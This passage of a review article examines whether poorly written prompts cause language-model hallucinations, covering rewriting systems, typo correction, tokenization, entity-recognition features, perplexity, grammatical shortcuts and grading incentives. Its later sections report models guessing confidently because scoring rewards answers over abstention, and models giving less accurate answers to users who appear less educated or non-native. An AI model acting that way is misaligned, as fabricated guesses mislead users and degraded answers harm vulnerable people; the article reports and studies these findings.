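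*Study finds*, an article on the technology news site Notebookcheck, called users "the real cause of AI hallucinations" in its headline. It claimed that models are more likely to hallucinate when input is unclear, impolite or poorly written, and it advised readers to use complete sentences, proper grammar and a polite tone. It also mentioned that rewriting users' messages had slightly reduced performance, which hardly supports that advice. New Scientist (2025) gave the same figures for style and made clear they came from Claude's scores.

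The advice to be polite also conflicts with another study from that month. *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that Penn State University researchers got the most accurate answers from their rudest prompts. According to NDTV's *Being Rude To ChatGPT May Make It Smarter*, the researchers tested GPT-4o with just over 250 prompts. One model and a few hundred prompts are too little evidence to recommend rudeness, but the study directly tested how tone affects accuracy, which Zhang and Yu didn't attempt.

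### Systems designed to reduce hallucination

Other researchers built rewriting systems specifically to reduce hallucination. In an early one, from 2024, Rawte and colleagues had GPT-3 write up to five paraphrases of a prompt. The system selected one based on how well it kept to the original topic and on estimates of how much each word influenced the model's output. The model's statements then had more support from web sources. But the paper presents the gains only in a chart, and it combines paraphrasing with extra training and special tokens meant to make the model pause, so it is unclear how much the paraphrasing contributed.

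Watson, Cho and Srishankar (2024), in *Is There No Such Thing As A Bad Question?*, tried to identify risky questions before a model answers them. GPT-3.5 answered each of 369,837 questions in its original wording and in five paraphrases, and a question counted as risky if any of the six answers was wrong. The researchers then trained a small classifier, HalluciBot, to predict this label from the question alone. It classified 69.5% of the test questions correctly, compared with 59% for always predicting "risky".

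GPT-3.5 then rewrote the questions that HalluciBot had flagged as risky. When GPT-3.5 wrote several versions and HalluciBot selected the best, 50.6% of the questions moved from risky to safe, compared with 14.8% when GPT-3.5 rewrote them without HalluciBot's help. However, HalluciBot also classified the rewrites as risky or safe, so the figure doesn't show whether the answers improved.

The paper's other main result is 95.7% accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where a question counts as correct if any of up to five answers was correct. This standard is very generous, since five random guesses at a four-option question would meet it 76% of the time. By the same standard, rewriting without HalluciBot's help scored 92.9%, and one version with its help scored only 90.2%.

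A side experiment is more informative about wording. When GPT-3.5 answered each question six times in its original wording, an average of 67.9% of answers were correct. When it answered the original and five paraphrases once each, 63.9% were correct. The paraphrases were presumably fluent, so fluent rewording doesn't help by itself. But the instructions asked for "radically different" versions, so some paraphrases may have changed the question's meaning.

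### Choosing a different rewrite for each question

Two of the same researchers then worked on a system that selects the kind of rewrite to suit the question. Cho, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *No One Size Fits All*, call it QueryBandits. GPT-4o first marks which of 17 features a question has, such as whether it needs specialist knowledge. The system then predicts how well each of five kinds of rewrite will work:

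expected score for a rewrite = sum of that rewrite's weights for the question's features

The right weights are unknown at first. The best version of the system draws weights at random from the range that fits the results so far, then uses the rewrite with the highest expected score under those weights. GPT-4o answers the rewritten question, and the system scores the answer and adjusts the weights accordingly. The random draws lead the system to try rewrites whose value is still uncertain. This method, Thompson sampling, is a standard solution to the bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find out which slot machine pays best.

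The table shows GPT-4o's average accuracy over 16 tests.

| Treatment of the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No rewrite | 68.1% |
| Always paraphrase | 68.2% |
| Always simplify | 68.2% |
| Always resolve vague references | 66.1% |
| Always define technical terms | 65.8% |
| Always add detail | 61.9% |
| Learned choice that ignores the question's features | 75.6% |
| Learned choice based on the question's features | 76.6% |

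No single rewrite suited every question. Paraphrasing and simplifying made almost no difference on average, while the other three made answers worse. Adding detail lowered accuracy the most overall, but the learned weights favored it for questions that need specialist knowledge. Simplifying tended to do badly on questions with superlatives, perhaps because it removed the comparison.

The gain of 8.5 points probably overstates what users could expect, because Cho and colleagues selected questions on which wording was known to matter. GPT-4o had answered each one correctly in the original wording but incorrectly in one to three of five paraphrases. In preliminary runs with the original wording, the system mostly learned to leave questions alone, and rewriting rarely improved accuracy. The researchers think GPT-4o had memorized many of the published questions, so any rewording would put it at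 a disadvantage.

Some of the gain is also hard to explain. According to the paper, the versions that ignore a question's features usually ended up using one kind of rewrite for each test. Such a version should score no higher than the best single option for that test. Those best options average only 69.0%, even with no rewrite counted as an option, so the reported 75.6% may partly reflect some other difference between the conditions.

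The paper also reports that QueryBandits' rewrites beat the original question 87.5% of the time. The score behind that figure includes the reply's similarity to the answer key, so when both answers are correct, a rewrite can win because its answer is worded more like the key. Neither this score nor the accuracy figures measure how often the model fabricates.

### Rewriters that know the answer

Rewriting brings much larger gains when the rewriter can supply what the question lacks. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite the benchmark questions that their classifier had flagged as underspecified. Each model then answered the other's rewrites. The table shows a judge model's scores, out of 100, before and after rewriting.

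| Question set | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 58.0 → 73.4 | 54.9 → 68.1 |
| HotpotQA | 42.2 → 61.3 | 45.3 → 60.5 |
| TriviaQA | 84.3 → 92.8 | 84.3 → 87.6 |
| FRAMES | 27.2 → 51.5 | 42.0 → 54.6 |

The gains were smallest on TriviaQA, which consists of quiz questions written to contain enough information for an answer.

Huang and colleagues point out that these results are an upper bound, because the rewriting model received the correct answer along with the question. It could have added hints as well as missing context. The researchers checked that the rewritten questions shared few words with the answers, but a phrase like "which American merchant" narrows the choice a good deal without using any words from the answer.

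The rewriting model also had to produce a question that the official answer fits "without dispute", even if that answer was doubtful. One question was who wrote the piece known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes The Bride". Gemini answered Richard Wagner, who did write the tune usually called "Here Comes the Bride", but the answer key lists Felix Mendelssohn. Rewriting the question to be about Mendelssohn's march would turn this error into a success, though the original reply was reasonable. Some of the improvement may come from fitting the questions to the answer key.

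Majurski and Matuszek report a similarly large gain from rewriting. GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose from 13.9% to 37.2% on a set of chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. The rewriting model was given the correct answer, along with background text from which another model had removed the answer. A judge model discarded rewrites that gave away more of the answer than the original question did, but a rewriter that knows the answer can still steer a question towards it in ways that a judge may miss.

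Adding the same background text to the original question without rewriting it did not consistently improve results. Majurski and Matuszek conclude that the rewriting itself made the questions clearer. That may be partly true, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of clearer wording from the effect of the rewriter's knowledge of the answer.

In QueryBandits, by contrast, the rewriter had to resolve vague references using only the original question, and accuracy fell by two points. The two experiments used different questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference makes sense because a rewriter given only "Who played Annie?" has to guess which film the user means. The answering model then receives that guess as if the user had written it.

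### How fluent rewrites cause errors

Rewriting can also remove information. *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (2026) examined mathematics problems that a model had solved in the original wording but not after rewriting. Some rewrites had shortened the problem so much that they left out a necessary quantity or condition. Instructions to keep the phrasing and not shorten the problem made these failures less common. Successful rewrites often stated a condition that the original had only implied.

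Lighter editing also did less harm in *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026), which tested searches for financial documents. Rewrites that kept all technical terms and added no conditions made the search results worse for 23.6% of queries, compared with 42.4% when the rewriter could expand and clarify freely. The test measured whether the search found relevant documents, so it doesn't show how often a model would have given a false answer.

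Some researchers rewrite prompts to cause hallucinations on purpose, so that they can build harder tests. In *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026), one strategy was to ask for more detail than the source text could support. GPT-3.5 used the word "elaborate" in 15 of its 24 rewrites of this kind, including one that asked for more about Mississippi's secession from the Union. Another strategy removed context, turning a question about cutting a particular angle into a request for a general guide to roof angles. Neither strategy requires bad spelling or grammar, because even a well-written prompt can lead a model to make things up if it asks for facts the model doesn't have.

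### Correcting spelling

Automatic typo correction helps less than one might expect. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Lee and Lee, 2026) tested it on four-option Korean exam questions. Korean writing combines letters into blocks, one per syllable, and a wrong keystroke can break up a block or produce a different valid one. The typos affected 5% to 25% of the syllables in each question. The table shows the average accuracy of four small models, calculated from the published scores.

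| Method | Clean questions | Questions with typos inside syllables |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 47.3% | 44.1% |
| Warn the model that there may be typos | 47.6% | 44.0% |
| Run a correction program first | 47.3% | 43.6% |
| Reason step by step | 51.4% | 47.5% |

The typos lowered scores by about three points, and running the correction program lowered them by another half point. The program fixed some errors but not others, and it sometimes produced a fluent question with a different meaning. In one case, it changed a question about accounting information into one about information in general. Warning the models about typos didn't help on average either. On a separate set of mathematics problems, the warning cut one model's score from 34% to 18% even when the questions had no typos.

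When models reasoned step by step, their accuracy on questions with typos rose slightly above their accuracy when answering clean questions directly. But step-by-step reasoning helped just as much on clean questions, so it improves answers in general and doesn't shrink the accuracy gap that typos cause.

People correcting their own messages have an advantage over these programs because they know what they meant. Proofreading should therefore recover most of the accuracy lost to typos, which was a few points in most experiments with a typo in about one word in ten. Names, numbers and technical terms are the most important to check, since the model may have no other way to work them out. A spell checker's suggestions are also worth checking. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) gives the example of "agentic", a common word in discussions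 of AI that spell checkers often flag as an error.

Better writing may bring other benefits. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) studied the effects of non-native English by giving 34 models almost 191,000 variants of real requests for help with writing. The models didn't copy misspellings into their replies, but they did mirror the prompt's vocabulary and rhetorical quality. Response quality differed substantially between the least and most fluent prompts. Someone who wants a polished letter therefore has good reason to write the request carefully, but the difference in quality doesn't show that fluent prompts prevent fabrication.

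### Adding missing facts and allowing "I don't know"

Adding a missing fact is likely to help more than polishing a sentence. Users can supply the name, place, date or document that the question depends on without knowing the answer. For example, adding "in the 1982 film" to "Who played Annie?" specifies which production is meant, which no paraphrase could do. Detail added for its own sake may not help, as the results for QueryBandits show. If users ask another model to improve a prompt, they should check that it hasn't added or removed conditions or guessed at missing information.

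None of these rewriting experiments tested whether it helps to tell a model that it may say "I don't know". The best evidence comes from Usman's experiment with missing replies to social media posts, where such an instruction greatly reduced fabrication in free text but seldom helped when a form required an entry. The requested format must therefore also allow an unknown value. A model that declines more often can also decline questions it would have answered correctly.

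## Explanations based on how the model reads damaged text

Bad wording could lead to bad answers in at least four ways. A typo may split a word into pieces that the model can't recognize as that word. A misspelt name may go unrecognized or be mistaken for a different one. Models may perform worse on unusual text, and they may respond to a sentence's grammatical pattern instead of its meaning. Only the explanation about names directly accounts for fabrication. The others mainly explain wrong answers, and much of the evidence for them comes from correctly spelt text.

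Several of the studies examine what happens inside the model. A model passes its tokens through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called the token's internal state. In most layers, an attention step first brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward step then transforms each token's state separately. Researchers can read these numbers, change them and see how the answer changes.

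### Words broken into unfamiliar pieces

A program called a tokenizer cuts each prompt into tokens, and a typo can change where the cuts fall. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "young" is one token, but "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg", neither of which has anything to do with youth. The model receives a number for each token rather than its letters, so it can't directly compare the spellings of "youneg" and "young". It has to combine the pieces into an internal state close to that of the original word. If that fails, it answers as if the word were missing or were a different one.

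Models are good at reassembling words that are split but correctly spelt. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token and split them into two to five pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They then checked whether the model's internal state at the last piece was closer to the original word than to any other token in its vocabulary. In a second test, they swapped, deleted or inserted a letter instead.

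| Change to the word | Original word recovered at the best layer | Recovered in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Split but correctly spelt | Over 80% | 93% |
| Misspelt | About 40% | 66% |

Splitting is therefore only part of the problem, because the model recovers far fewer words when the letters are also wrong. But the test is strict, and a model could still use a weaker trace of a word it fails to recover, or work out the meaning from the rest of the sentence. This may be why a typo in one word out of ten usually lowers accuracy by only a few points.

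Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced how models reassemble a word from its pieces. In Llama 2 7B, this begins in the second of 32 layers. The attention step sends a weak signal from the earlier piece to the last one, and the feedforward step combines this signal with the last piece to form something close to the whole word. To test this, they compared pairs of words that end in the same piece, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or", where the model rebuilt one word well and the other badly. They copied the output of that attention step from the successful word into the failed one, for example from "poor" into "error". On average, this moved the model's later internal state 53% of the way towards the successful word. The same two stages appeared in 12 models from eight families.

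Whether the model still recognizes a split word depends on the exact pieces the word is split into. The table shows how similar the model's internal state for the split word was to its state for the intact word, where 1 is the highest possible score.

| Word | Pieces | Similarity to the intact word |
|---|---|---|
| folder | fo + lder | 0.94 |
| poor | po + or | 0.91 |
| food | fo + od | 0.51 |
| error | err + or | 0.48 |

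Llama 2 can fail to rebuild a word from a split that looks harmless to a person. Busigin and Pinter found that it rebuilt "advanced" from "ad" and "vanced" but not from "advance" and "d". After the second split, it predicted endings such as "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". Failed reassembly also changes what the model writes. For the fifth of words that it rebuilt best, its most likely next token was the same as for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the fifth that it rebuilt worst. The study tested only correctly spelt words that are also single tokens in the model's vocabulary, which excludes typos and most names.

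*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models need the rebuilt words to answer questions. The researchers fed models correctly spelt questions one character at a time. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B lost 2 to 9 points of accuracy on four sets of questions, while the smaller Llama 3.2 3B lost 31 to 36. When the researchers erased the rebuilt words from the internal states, starting in the early layers, accuracy fell substantially. Erasing them only in later layers made little difference, presumably because the model had already used them. This is good evidence that models answer from the rebuilt words rather than directly from the characters. It doesn't explain why some models cope better than others, since Qwen rebuilt a smaller share of the words than Llama did (51–55%, compared with 56–71%) but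 lost far less accuracy.

Tsuji and colleagues looked for parts of a model that specialize in repairing typos. They gave models dictionary definitions, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word ("cygnet"). They kept only the definitions that the model answered correctly without typos, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important word. They found the 0.5% of neurons (individual values computed in the feedforward steps) that responded most strongly to typos, compared with both clean text and correctly spelt text split into the same number of tokens. The table shows accuracy after they switched off either these neurons or the same number chosen at random.

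| Model | Neurons switched off | Clean definition | Definition with one typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 100% | 86% |
| | Random | 98% | 87% |
| | Typo neurons | 84% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 100% | 93% |
| | Random | 99% | 96% |
| | Typo neurons | 93% | 90% |
| Gemma 2 27B | None | 100% | 95% |
| | Random | 98% | 94% |
| | Typo neurons | 96% | 91% |

Switching off the "typo neurons" hurt performance on clean definitions at least as much as on misspelt ones, so these neurons probably help with language in general. Models may repair typos with the same mechanisms they use to read ordinary text, which would fit the finding that warning a model about typos doesn't help on average.

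A model can also often work out a damaged word from its context. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) examined what happens when the inner letters of English words are scrambled. Only about 0.12% of the distinct words in a large collection of British English become indistinguishable from another word, as "form" and "from" do. The researchers removed these ambiguous words from 2.6 million sentences and had BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, choose between the candidates. It chose correctly 96.6% of the time. Because the rest of each sentence was clean, the result shows how much information the context holds but doesn't show how well a chat model reads a message full of typos.

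If broken tokens cause the errors, a misspelling should do harm only when the model fails to repair it. Researchers could test this with several misspellings of the same word that people find equally easy to read. If the misspellings the model repaired caused as many wrong answers as the ones it didn't, the explanation would be wrong. Busigin and Pinter have a tool that might help, because it predicts from the early layers whether a model will rebuild a split word. Given one word that the model rebuilds and one that it doesn't, the tool ranks them correctly 94% to 97% of the time. Researchers would first need to check that it works on misspelt words.

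A lost word can explain why a model answers the wrong question or gets a sum wrong, but not why it would invent something instead of requesting clarification. That depends on how the model assesses whether it has enough information to answer.

### Names the model doesn't recognize

Chat models may decline factual questions by default and answer only when something overrides that default. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers broke the model's internal states into features, patterns of activity that each tend to correspond to a recognizable concept. One group of features was active by default and led the model to reply that it had too little information. A famous name, such as Michael Jordan, activated "known entity" features, which suppressed the default group, and the model answered. An unfamiliar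 name, Michael Batkin, didn't activate the "known entity" features, so the model declined.

The researchers also made the model hallucinate that Batkin plays chess by artificially activating the "known answer" features. Something similar can happen without any interference if a name is familiar to the model but the model has little other information about the person. The name suppresses the default refusal, so the model answers without the facts. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write.

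Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found related features in two Gemma 2 models and a Llama model. They asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For every feature, they calculated:

separation score = share of unknown names that activate the feature − share of known names that activate it

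A score near 1 means the feature is active almost only for unknown names. Reversing the subtraction identifies features for known names. The best features worked for all four kinds of name. One feature for unknown names was active for the invented film "20 Angry Men", the invented song "Turquoise Submarine" and "Michael Joordan".

These features affected whether the model answered. On 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the unknown-name feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost every time, and removing that feature's influence made it decline much less often. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case it made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The unknown-name feature also weakened the attention steps that normally retrieve facts about a name, so it may interfere with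 recall as well as encourage the model to decline.

A typo in a name could therefore leave the model's answer unchanged, make it abstain, or make it hallucinate. If the model restores the name, it answers as usual. If the name remains unfamiliar, as "Michael Joordan" apparently did, the default stays on and the model declines a question it could have answered. If the misspelt name looks familiar enough to suppress the default but leads to the wrong facts or to none, the model has to guess and answers confidently.

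Models do give false answers about people whose names are misspelt. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) collected alternative names from Wikipedia's redirects, which take readers from a variant of a title to the right article. They asked 13 models the same factual questions using both the standard name and the variant. Pythia-12B, an older model, correctly gave Stan Coveleski's occupation as "baseball player", but for "Stan Covaleski" it answered "actor". Removing the full stops from "J. M. Coetzee" did not change its answer about where he was born.

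Across the 13 models, changes in punctuation, capitals or accents altered the fewest results, while pseudonyms, abbreviations and other alternative names altered the most. Common errors fell in between, but that category includes wrong names such as "Christian Ronaldo" as well as misspellings, so it doesn't isolate the effect of typos. In some cases, a model answered correctly only under the variant name. The misspellings are common enough to have Wikipedia redirects, so many of them may have appeared in the models' training data, and a new typo could do more harm.

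Answers were more often correct when the specific form of the name was common in the training text, but also when the text often mentioned the person or thing under any name. A typo may therefore be less risky in a famous name than in an obscure one, although users are more likely to misspell obscure names.

These results fit the idea of a false match, but they don't confirm it. The answer "actor" is a false statement about a real baseball player, so it is a hallucination but not a fabrication. Nishida and colleagues prompted the models with a series of answered questions, which encourages them to answer every time. They scored the replies only as right or wrong, so their results don't show how often a chat model would have declined to answer. Ferrando and colleagues gave one misspelt name as an example but mostly compared real names with unfamiliar ones. Anthropic cautions that its method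 captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts. In one of its tests, activating the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

Researchers could test this explanation by misspelling hundreds of names, recording which features become active, and then asking a chat model about each name. The model should invent facts when a misspelt name activates the known-name features without leading to the right facts, and decline to answer when it activates only the unknown-name features. If the model invented facts equally often in both groups, the features wouldn't explain why it invents facts about some misspelt names and declines to answer about others.

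This account is consistent with the earlier results for software packages, where models accepted invented names far more often than misspelt ones. A model may treat an invented name made of common parts as a familiar one, though nobody has checked the models' internal features on those requests. If the account is right, a plausible, correctly spelt name is more likely to cause fabrication than an obvious typo.

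### Text that the model finds improbable

A broader explanation is that models perform best on text similar to their training data. Less of that data resembles an unusual prompt, so the model's answer may be less accurate.

Researchers measure how unusual a text is for a model by its perplexity, which they calculate from the probabilities that the model gives to the text's *N* tokens:

perplexity = (1 ÷ product of the probabilities of all *N* tokens)^(1/*N*)

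If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. If a typo turns the last word into two tokens with probabilities of 1/1,024 and 1/2, the perplexity of the four tokens rises to about 11.3.

*Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (Gonen et al., 2022) compared different wordings of instructions for the same tasks and found that wordings with lower perplexity tended to produce better results. This was useful for the models of the time, which had not been trained as chat assistants, but it is now mainly of historical interest. The study also correlated perplexity with results across whole instructions and did not test typos.

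Newer results fit the explanation poorly. Questions broken into single characters must be very unusual for a model that learned from whole words, but two of the three models that Yang and colleagues tested lost less than 10 points. Rare words should also raise perplexity, as should the wrong words with the same sound in the Japanese experiment, but neither seemed to affect accuracy much.

Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a prompt is complete. "Who played Annie?" should have fairly low perplexity, but a misspelt version that includes the film's year would be much easier to answer correctly, despite its higher perplexity. Choosing the wording with the lower perplexity could therefore produce a worse prompt.

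Researchers could test this explanation by comparing a typo with an unusual but correctly spelt synonym that raises perplexity by the same amount. If the explanation is right, the two should lower accuracy equally. If only the typo lowered accuracy, the cause would have to be something more specific, such as a failure to reassemble the word. Perplexity can at most explain why accuracy falls, not why the additional errors should be inventions rather than abstentions, misread requests or arithmetic mistakes.

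### Sentence patterns as shortcuts

Models can also rely too much on grammatical form. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model answered "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless string with the same grammatical pattern (adverb, verb, name, verb). The researchers suggest that a model learns to associate a pattern with a topic because the two often occur together in training. It then gives the kind of answer that usually goes with the pattern, even if the words mean something else or nothing at all.

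To test this, they trained OLMo 2 models on about 21,600 sentences stating simple facts, with a different grammatical pattern for each type of fact. Sentences about which country a place is in had the form "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France." The models then had to complete new versions of the sentences. Some used the pattern for that type of fact, while others used the pattern for a different type, such as a work's genre. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters.

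| Wording | With the usual pattern for that type of fact | With another type's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Same words as in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words of the same word classes | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

Using the wrong pattern more than halved the model's accuracy on the training wording, so it had learned to rely on the pattern. But the Paris example isn't typical. With random words in the usual pattern, the three instruction-trained models gave the expected answer only 13% to 24% of the time. Zewe's MIT News article, *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, gives the impression that models often answered nonsense questions correctly, which is true of a few examples but not of these averages. The word "Paris" alone also suggests "France", so a model could give that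 answer without using the pattern.

The high score for antonyms is weaker evidence than it looks. In one of the antonym sentences, a place is "perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" its country. Lacking a detachment still suggests a connection, so the sentence gives some support for the same answer.

The experiment also made the shortcut unusually useful. Shaib and colleagues deliberately kept the wording neutral so that it wouldn't reveal whether the missing item was a country, a capital or something else. This left the grammatical pattern as one of the few clues to the expected answer. In one case, a model had to complete a sentence saying that the United Kingdom has "a fundamental association with" something. It answered "England" and got no credit because the expected answer was London. That looks more like an underspecified prompt than a failure to understand language. People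 usually specify what they are asking for in real questions, so the model can rely less on grammar.

Shaib and colleagues also tested models that hadn't received this special training. When GPT-4o judged the mood of tweets using instructions reworded with synonyms, its accuracy was 69% for familiar patterns and 36% for unfamiliar ones. However, the researchers defined a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with the original wording, and as unfamiliar if it hadn't. We would expect a model to do worse on rewordings of prompts it had already failed, whatever the reason for the failure. The researchers describe their conclusions about GPT-4o as speculative because they don't know whether its training included these instructions.

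The sentence-pattern explanation predicts that breaking a prompt's sentence pattern will cause more errors than misspelling its words, provided that people find both versions equally easy to understand. For example, "Since two days I have pain" should cause more errors than a correctly ordered sentence with a few typos. None of the typo experiments tested this. If a large paired experiment found that scrambled grammar caused no more errors than typos, sentence patterns would be a poor explanation for errors on ungrammatical prompts.

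Familiar sentence patterns mostly explain wrong answers, such as naming a country when the question is about food. They might also contribute to hallucination by leading a model to answer a question that has no answer, and Shaib and colleagues present preliminary examples of this. But a carefully written question is more likely than a careless one to contain the familiar pattern that triggers the error.

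## Explanations based on guessing and on inferences about the writer

A model can read a prompt correctly and still give a false answer. Its training may have rewarded guessing, or it may adapt its answer to the kind of person who seems to be writing. Careless wording may also accompany false answers without causing them, if people tend to write carelessly when they ask questions that models get wrong anyway.

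### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations start with gaps in what a model learns in pretraining and persist because of how developers grade models. In a simplified setting with arbitrary facts such as birthdays, they prove that a pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about capital cities, which the training text mentions many times.

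Grading determines what a model should do when it reaches such a gap. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so it should answer even when *p* is 1%. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, the calculation changes:

expected score for answering = *p* − *L* × (1 − *p*)

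This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L* ÷ (1 + *L*). The model should therefore abstain when it is less than 50% sure if the penalty is 1, less than 75% sure if it is 3, and less than 90% sure if it is 9. (The 2025 preprint from OpenAI pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, which is a slip.)

The table applies the formula to three versions of the Nobel Prize question. The chances of matching the answer key are invented, and abstaining always scores zero.

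| Version | Chance of being right | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Misspelt | 93% | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Name missing | 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, the model should answer all three, and it will be wrong 5%, 7% and 60% of the time. If guessing is the cause, wrong answers should therefore rise a lot for vague prompts but only a little for misspelt ones, because a typo that the model can repair barely changes its chance of being right. A misspelt name that the model can't restore should have the same effect as a missing name. With a penalty, the model should ask who "she" is. A typo could then push a borderline question below the threshold for answering, but this would make the model abstain rather than give a wrong answer.

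### Whether models respond to the incentive

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests, nine of which gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some hallucinations can get 5 or 6. Tests usually give no credit for requests for clarification either.

Their experiment with GPT-5-mini shows how much a model's guessing can vary while its knowledge stays the same. They asked it 4,326 factual questions, first without mentioning the scoring and then with a note that abstaining would earn no credit.

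| GPT-5-mini | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Told to make its best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

A single clear, correctly spelt instruction added 56 wrong answers per hundred questions, far more than moderate typos did in any of the earlier experiments. Announcing a penalty for wrong answers has a weaker, opposite effect. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 declined more questions as the stated penalty rose. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

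Training experiments test the incentive more directly, because researchers can change the reward and keep everything else the same. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
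| None, but told to decline when unsure | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| 1 point for a right answer, 0 for anything else | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| Also lose 1 point for a wrong answer | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |

Rewarding only right answers eliminated abstention, as the calculation predicts, but it didn't increase the number of wrong answers because the model also got better at finding the right ones. The penalty cut wrong answers by about three-quarters but also eliminated many right ones. Gao and colleagues then tried a reward that depended on whether the model could answer the question. The model answered each question several times. If any attempt was right, the program penalized abstaining, and if none was, it rewarded abstaining. With this reward, the model answered 42.7% of questions correctly and 16.7% incorrectly.

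But models don't follow the reward perfectly. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), admitting uncertainty earned as much as a right answer, so a model that maximized its score would have declined every question. Qwen3-8B declined 55.2% of the questions in one set. Its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, so it mostly declined questions it would have got wrong.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) provide the closest evidence on vague prompts. They made mathematics problems unanswerable, for example by replacing "the set {1, 2, 3, …, 2015}" with "the set of some positive integers". After ordinary training that rewarded correct solutions, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters declined to answer at most 8% of a separate set of unanswerable word problems. When a tenth of the training problems were unanswerable and the training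 rewarded "I don't know" for those, the three models declined 79% to 85%. Their accuracy on solvable problems fell by up to 8 points, depending on the test. A model with 1.5 billion parameters hardly learned to decline the unanswerable problems.

These results make guessing a good explanation for wrong answers to incomplete questions, at least in small models. None of these training experiments added typos, so the prediction that misspellings cause far fewer wrong answers than missing information does comes only from the calculation.

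OpenAI's preprint raises a serious objection to applying the theory to vague prompts. If a user asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about mobile phones may be true, and the theory doesn't count it as an error because nothing in the prompt rules it out. The proof about pretraining therefore doesn't cover questions whose meaning depends on what the user had in mind. The objection doesn't affect the scoring argument, because a test compares each reply with one answer key even when the question has several reasonable readings. A model trained or selected on such questions still gains by picking a reading and answering.

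But the objection does limit what guessing explains, because a model can misread a request without stating anything false. Its guess becomes a hallucination only when it also lacks the facts for the interpretation it picked. And if models only maximized their scores, they would never ask for clarification, yet Sadi and colleagues found that they asked for it or declined to answer on about a third of questions with a missing name. Other parts of their training must encourage asking.

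### Answers that depend on who seems to be asking

A careless message may also suggest that its writer has little education or is still learning English. A model might then give a worse answer even though it understood the question. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested this with GPT-4, the 2024 version of Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B. The models answered 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams, with and without a short biography placed before the question.

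The main biographies described a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston, an astrophysicist from Mumbai with imperfect English, a Texan named Jimmy who "didn't get much schoolin'", and Alexei, from a Russian village, with little schooling or English. On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for the less educated users and for the non-native speakers. On the science questions, GPT-4's drops in accuracy were not significant. Overall, accuracy fell most for the user with both little education and limited English.

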